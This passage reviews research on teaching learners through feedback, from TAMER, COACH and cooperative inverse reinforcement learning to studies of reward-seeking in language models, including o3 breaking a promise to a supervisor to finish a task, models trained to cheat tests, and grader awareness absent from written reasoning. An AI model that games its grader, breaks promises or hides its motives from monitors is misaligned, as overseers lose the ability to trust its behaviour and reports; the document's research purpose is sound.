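Faro et al. and Liu, Yu et al. measured whether their models solved more problems, but not which goals the models had learned. A direct test of the goals would resemble the cheese experiments. Researchers could train coding models on tasks where passing the tests and following the specification almost always coincide, and reward the models correctly in the rare cases where the two conflict. Some models would train on a fixed mix of these tasks and others on a mix chosen by regret. Researchers could then check whether each model follows the specification in new kinds of conflict.

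## Teachers who plan for how the learner will learn

The adversary in the maze experiments chooses situations that the learner handles badly. A trainer can also plan cooperatively, by predicting how the learner will interpret each signal and choosing the one that teaches it most. Most of the main results on such trainers date from 2009 to 2019, before language models became assistants, and involve small grids, simple robots and simple classifiers. They are still useful because they concern what people mean by their feedback, which matters for any learner trained on human judgements.

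### Training an agent by hand

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes its recent actions, for example by pressing buttons. The agent learns to predict how much reward the person would give for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the predicted reward for the current action, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered the action's long-term effects. In tests on two tasks, people with no special training taught agents a good policy faster than standard algorithms learned one on their own.

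TAMER predicts a person's feedback from only the situation and the action, so it treats that feedback as a score that doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. Knox and Stone suspected that this was too simple, since people probably raise their standards as an agent improves. They chose a learning method that could follow gradual changes but did not test whether people's standards rise.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did test it. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones, but the dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it cut through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour. Here is how participants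 rated the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through green | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18.0 |

Trainers tended to praise a step if the dog had previously done worse, and to criticize the same step if it had previously done as well or better. The difference between those last two groups was not statistically significant. Human trainers therefore adapt their feedback even within a short session, and a learner that treats that feedback as a fixed score will misread it.

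MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, for this kind of feedback. It treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −5. By then the best route's advantage has fallen to about 0, which fits how people tend to praise a skill less as the learner masters it.

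COACH adjusts the agent after each rating by:

learning rate × rating × gradient of the log-probability of the action

Praise always makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If ratings equal the advantage on average, the agent converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

In a test on a small wheeled robot, a trainer used TAMER to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, and it moved forward. TAMER had come to predict more than one reward for staying still, so the single reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, the same reward would have strengthened the correct behaviour.

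The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that suit COACH, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary users would do. The advantage matches people's feedback only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet participants rated it −18.3, perhaps because two rounds of their feedback had made no difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

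### Praise as a message

A person might give a reward as an incentive for the learner to collect, or as a message that the last action was right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task that separates the two. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four squares are garden. The teacher wants the dog to follow the path into the house.

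Suppose the teacher gives 0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each wrong one and 1 for entering the house. The direct route takes four steps, earns 2.5 and ends the round. But the dog could also walk in a circle:

| Step | Up | Up | Right | Down, into the garden | Down | Left, out of the garden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is then back where it started and can go round again. Three laps earn 3.0, more than going into the house. A learner that reads each reward as a message will work out the four correct steps and finish. A learner that wants as much reward as possible, and cares enough about later rewards, will keep circling. The teacher can prevent this by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing wrong steps enough to cancel the praise earned on each lap.

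Most people do neither. In the first experiment, 39 participants rated every possible move, each made by a different dog, and 36 of them created at least one loop with a positive total reward. Longer loops counted only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find them worthwhile. The circle in the table gave a total reward of 1.20 on average. Fifteen participants broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth.

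People gave less praise as a dog improved, but they were still rewarding the steps along the way after it had done the task perfectly for seven rounds in a row.

The last set of experiments used dogs, or in one version a child, that actually learned from the feedback. In each version, 180 people taught one of six algorithms for ten rounds. Four maximised reward and two treated it as a message. All six generally learned to stay on the path, but participants were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that treated reward as a message. The reward maximisers often collected praise on the path without going into the house. All six could learn the whole task, however, from simulated teachers that rewarded only the finish and punished wrong moves.

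Participants did not cut their praise more for the learners that were exploiting it. In one version, they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which exploited it best. A trainer can therefore adapt to a learner's progress and still fail to correct reward hacking. The sessions were short and used cartoon learners, and people might change their approach with more practice or more at stake.

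A language model that receives one score for a finished answer can't collect praise in quite this way, but an agent rewarded for each promising step of a long task could.

### A goal that only the human knows

If people's signals are messages about a goal, a learner could treat them as evidence and never maximise them directly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The game consists of:

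- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state after both players act
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and a hidden parameter θ, which represents what the human wants
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

Both players know the distribution of θ, but only the human observes its value. They receive the same reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, without extra reward for either.

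Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal by assuming that the person is pursuing it as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

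Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects an expert demonstration.

| Human makes | Value | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples (expert) | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each (instructive) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, so the robot concludes only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes far too many staples. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 but gain 4.1 because the robot chooses better.

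Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and, by symmetry, about 0.554. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator also visited other rewarding places. The robot inferred the reward more accurately from the instructive demonstrations and then earned more reward itself. But the demonstrator was a program, so this doesn't establish that people would teach equally well.

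Computing the best pair of policies for such a game is also hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. But a best pair of policies works only if both players follow it, and designers can't program the human to do so.

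### Choosing examples for a known learner

In machine teaching, the teacher knows the target and looks for examples that will lead a learner to it. Researchers originally looked for the smallest set of examples to provide all at once. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai et al., 2017) instead lets the teacher watch the learner and pick one example at a time. In game theory terms, the teacher is the leader and the learner is a follower with a fixed update rule.

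Their best-informed teacher knows the target parameters w*, the learner's current parameters w, its loss function and its learning rate η. If an example produces the gradient g, one training step changes the squared distance between w and w* by:

η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

The teacher picks the example that minimises this expression. Liu and colleagues interpret ‖g‖² as the example's difficulty for the learner and the other term as its usefulness, which is greatest when the correction points towards the target. The teacher tends to pick easy examples early in training, when gradients are large, and harder ones when the learner is near the target.

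Suppose a learner predicts w × x, where the correct value of w is 10, and starts with w = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. With the usual squared loss, training on an example with input x multiplies the error in w by 1 − 0.1x².

| Input in every example | Error at start | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 10 | 9 | 7.3 |
| x = 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| x = 5 | 10 | 15 | 33.8 |

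All three teachers give correct answers, but inputs of 5 make the learner overshoot further each time. A teacher that wrongly believed the learning rate was 0.04 would choose those inputs, expecting to finish in one step. Planning for how a learner will learn can therefore be worse than not planning, unless the teacher checks its prediction against what the learner does.

Liu and colleagues prove that a learner taught by the fully informed teacher never converges more slowly than one given random examples. The proof requires that, of any two learners, the one closer to the target is still closer after each receives its best possible next example. Squared loss meets this condition if the teacher can use any input up to a fixed size.

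The stronger guarantee applies when the teacher can construct its own examples and the loss function meets a further condition. Each example then removes at least a fixed fraction of the learner's remaining distance to the target, so the number of examples needed to get within ε of the target grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). If each example removes 10%, it takes 44 examples to bring the distance below 1% of its starting value and 88 to bring it below 0.01%.

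In experiments, the teachers sped up learning on artificial data and handwritten digits, and in training the last layer of an image classifier. Order mattered too, since a learner given the fully informed teacher's examples in random order learned more slowly. Of the teachers with less information, one had access only to the learner's outputs, and another built its own imitation of the learner. On handwritten digits, the imitating teacher did nearly as well as the fully informed one.

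The proofs cover simple linear learners, and the teacher must already know the target. Nobody knows which parameters would give a language model exactly the right values, and a developer who did could copy them into the model without any teaching. The guarantees also cover only how fast a learner reaches the target, not whether the target is good. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same approach to mislead a recommendation system with fake clicks.

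*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) moved towards teachers that can't observe the learner's internal state. *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to targets that a fixed set of parameters can't describe.

With language models, a teacher can instead learn from experience which signals help a particular learner. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained a writing critic this way.

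### When the learner misjudges its teacher

A learner can also be wrong about its teacher. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares literal humans, who simply pursue a goal, with pedagogic humans, who act to inform a robot about it. It also compares literal robots, which assume that the human is literal, with pedagogic robots, which assume that the human is teaching. Both kinds of robot treat behaviour as evidence about the goal, unlike the learners that circled the garden to collect praise.

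In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it starts with both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal human chooses grass or pavement at random, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the human takes the pavement, a literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the human is teaching and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the human was actually literal, the pedagogic robot is certain of the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases, when grass is allowed but the human happens to take the pavement.

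Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in any game where the human and robot share a payoff. The numbers here are made up to illustrate it.

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 100 | 60 |
| Literal robot | 90 | 80 |

The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so 100 can't be lower than 90.
2. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal human would, so 90 can't be lower than 80.
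3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so 80 can't be lower than 60.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human, and the literal robot's worst case is better than the pedagogic robot's.

This doesn't prove that robots should always be literal. A robot can't choose its human, so it needs to know how likely the human is to be teaching. With these numbers, a robot that assumes its human is teaching gains 10 if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, so the assumption helps on average when the chance that the human is teaching is above two-thirds. The theorem doesn't determine how large the gain and loss are in practice.

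Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, making eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the other condition, they also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. These participants often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show which colours were safe.

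As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot's extra assumption did not help it even when people were teaching, which is the situation it was designed for. The literal robot was slightly more accurate in that case, though the difference was not significant.

One reason is that people don't all teach in the same way. In the teaching condition, the pedagogic model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

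Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at revealing what they want. Milli and Dragan demonstrate this with two possible goals, three possible signals and nine observations. One signal occurs only under the first goal and another only under the second, so any sensible model interprets those correctly. The remaining signal is ambiguous. Model A predicts the nine signals four times as well as model B overall, mainly because it is better at predicting how often the unambiguous signals occur. But B is better at interpreting the ambiguous one, so it gives the true goals a joint probability of 14.8%, compared with 12.5% for A. (The paper prints a lower figure for B, but its own probability tables give 14.8%.)

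Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach, which may mean keeping them simple. Their data can't test this, because participants gave their demonstrations in advance and believed the learner was another person. A teacher who watches the learner could notice a misunderstanding and correct it. The participants who trained virtual dogs judged the dogs' ability accurately, with an average correlation of about 0.95 between rated and true ability. But when other participants taught dogs that exploited their praise, they mostly kept praising the same steps.

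## Learning the goal or learning to please the grader

When a trainer keeps correcting its own mistakes, as Dynalize does with its penalties, each exploit eventually stops earning reward. The learner can still keep earning reward in two ways, either by doing what the developers intended or by working out what the current grader rewards and producing that.

In the worked example with honest, padded and flattering answers, suppose the trainer that keeps its old corrections scores three learners. One always pads its answers, one is always honest, and one gives whatever kind of answer scores highest at the time.

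| Learner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total | Total under the frozen trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pads | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Always honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Pleases the grader | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Retraining makes honesty score higher than padding, but pleasing the grader still scores highest while the grader has faults. By round 4 the scores are correct, and from then on the honest learner and the learner that pleases the grader score the same. The two would behave differently only where the grader is wrong or absent.

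Højmark and colleagues call the second strategy reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker with a good grader may never hack. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing only on reward misses similar motivations that are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might pursue high scores only because it cares whether its developers keep using it.

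### Giving a model new beliefs about its grader

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is trying to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Apparently stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But a model can also act on such a belief without writing it down. The paper cites an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This is evidence of awareness, not of reward-seeking, but someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed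 it.

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt is unreliable too, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They choose two interchangeable styles of code, such as building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with an ordinary loop.
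2. They generate thousands of artificial news articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other set reverses this.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

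A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences, a negative gap means it follows users' preferences, and an indifferent model scores about 0. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

The documents include a party with the opposite preference because, in early experiments where they covered only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it. Giving users the opposite preference rules out that assumption.

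Percentages also have little room to move near 0% or 100%, so the main results use log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)). On that scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, and going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the intended party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the gaps for the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had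 picked up the cheating less strongly. The measure therefore seems good at detecting a change within one model, but a gap near zero is harder to interpret.

### What changed over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four versions of o3 saved between the early and late stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They used three pairs of coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Combining the three pairs of styles with the six possible pairs of parties, in two directions, gave 36 retrained copies of each version. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

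On average, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on ordinary programming exercises and tasks with an ethical dilemma, where for some pairs of parties it was uncertain or slightly reversed.

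More reward-seeking is the most likely explanation for the rise, since the researchers examined several others and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. One alternative they considered is that a later version might have absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge an existing lean towards the grader. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and the leadership will show no gap however well it remembers their wishes. Recall of the documents also remained low on some tasks, which leaves some doubt about the reward-seeking explanation.

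The most striking result came from a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could then complete the work only by using that tool. The new documents put finishing the task in conflict with honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap (points) |
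|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make the late version more dishonest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. The late version then kept its word 91% of the time, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

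This is direct evidence about learned values, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed what it believed about its grader. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late version was the more honest of the two. Both versions predate safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

The trend may not be general either, since the rise in o3 has so far been found in only one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project. Perhaps only some training runs produce reward-seeking, or perhaps Olmo 3 did not absorb the documents in the same way.

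### How a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can be anything that varies among a model's outputs, such as a verbal habit or reasoning about the grader, so the framework can help researchers study why training might make a model more interested in its grader. It is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training "should" produce with quantities researchers can compare and test.

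*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works on the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. For a trait that depends only on the text of an answer, the selection part of the equation reduces to:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, z)

Here z is the level of the trait in an answer, w is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait gain more probability.

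Suppose 20% of a learner's answers open with "Okay", and 80% of those are good, compared with 42.5% of the rest, so half of all answers are good. If an update multiplies the probability of every good answer by 1.2 and of every bad one by 0.8, the share opening with "Okay" becomes 0.2 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), or 22.4%. "Okay" becomes more common because it tends to accompany good answers, even though the reward doesn't depend on how an answer opens.

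*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests this on a learner with a small, fixed set of actions, so that every term can be calculated exactly. Traits that went with high reward became more common and those that went with low reward became rarer, and the equation matched both changes closely. This agreement is expected, since the equation is an identity once w is known. The hard part is predicting w. In a large network, strengthening one answer also changes the probability of many others, and an equation that describes a change after it happens can't be used to predict which ones.

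### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A simplified calculation shows why this could happen.

Suppose a learner starts out using a task-specific trick 10% of the time and reasoning about the grader 0.1% of the time. Both earn full reward, and training strengthens each strategy in proportion to its use. With a single task, the trick gets 100 times as much reinforcement. If the same training is spread over 1,000 tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets a thousandth of the practice. Reasoning about the grader gets some practice on every task, so it receives ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick. The two get equal reinforcement at 100 tasks, or at 1,000 if the learner starts out reasoning about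 the grader a tenth as often.

*Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail. The boundary between the conditions where it prevails and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

But reading a request carefully and doing what it asks also works across environments. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't by itself favour pleasing the grader over doing what was intended. Which of those two the learner adopts depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader's mistakes let one earn a higher score than the other. A language model that has already learned to follow instructions probably starts out strongly favouring the intended strategy, but the o3 results are a reason not to rely on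 that lasting.

### Does an adaptive trainer encourage it?

Neither study compares a frozen trainer with an adaptive one. Højmark and colleagues compare earlier and later versions from one run, and the prediction about variety concerns the range of environments, which a frozen trainer can also make very wide. The claim that an adaptive trainer encourages reward-seeking is therefore an inference. The reasoning is that a changing grader, like a wide range of tasks, makes each narrow exploit short-lived, so more of the reward goes to whatever works under every version of the grader.

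Corrections might also teach the learner about the grader. If developers penalise a reward-seeker for lying, it may learn only that this grader checks for lies. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

The objection to this inference is that changing the training situations can rule out every stand-in for the intended goal. The regret theorems give conditions under which a learner that pursues the corner instead of the cheese can't pass. This argument is strong for stand-ins like corners and dishes, but it is weaker here because the theorems assume a correct reward. When the reward is correct, doing what the grader rewards and doing what was intended lead to the same behavior in every training situation, so no choice of situations can separate them.

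I think the strongest objection in the worked example is that a learner that aims to please the grader needs information about what the grader currently rewards.

A learner that always gave the kind of answer favoured in the previous round would pad in rounds 1 and 2, flatter in round 3 and be honest in round 4. Under the same scoring, it would get 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0, a total of 2.8, compared with the honest learner's 3.4. A grader that changes without warning can therefore make honesty the better strategy. Announcing the changes, for example in a visible rubric, makes the grader easier to please.

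*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when developers train a model on a sequence of different objectives, the result depends on whether the model can tell the training environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same internal machinery. Possible outcomes include generalists, policies that behave differently in each environment, and "strategy churn", which resembles the worked example's endless switching between padding and flattery.

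Researchers could test the inference by training two copies of a model for the same time, one against a frozen grader and one against a grader they keep correcting, and measuring the grader gap at intervals. They could also train a third copy against a changing grader whose current rule the model can read, to see how much the gap depends on knowing the rule.

### How long to go on updating

If o3 became more attentive to its grader as training continued, stopping sooner might seem the obvious remedy. Steven Byrnes considers the general problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), using a hypothetical "brain-like" AI. Its reward function is fixed, comparable to human pain, hunger and social drives, and its learning algorithm keeps shaping its desires to predict that reward more accurately.

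Byrnes argues that if the shaping goes on too long, the AI's desires fit the reward function too well, including its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the AI may come to favour forcing people to approve. If the shaping stops too early, the AI will meet possibilities its desires never covered. A person in that position would think it over and keep consulting their social instincts. Byrnes is unsure what the AI would do, and suggests it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

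One reply is that an AI might think it over as a person does, since language models can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral questions. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle what the AI would base its reasoning on once its desires have stopped changing. Another reply is that "too long" and "too briefly" wrongly suggest a safe middle, since an AI could have both problems at once.

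The experiments with simpler learners support this second reply. In the maze with the dish, much longer training under a correct reward gradually weakened the learner's preference for the dish. In the counselling experiment, longer training under a faulty reward model spread stock phrases and worse habits. The right length of training depended on whether the reward correctly scored what the learner was doing at the time, and a reward can score some behaviour in a single run well and some badly. More updating may not erase earlier preferences, since the agents that Brown and Young trained on two targets in turn kept some preference for features of the first.

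Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training rather than after release. A developer could then change the grader or return to an earlier version of the model when the gap starts to grow. But repeatedly keeping the version with the smallest gap would select for models that pass a fixed test, and some might pass because the documents failed to change their beliefs.
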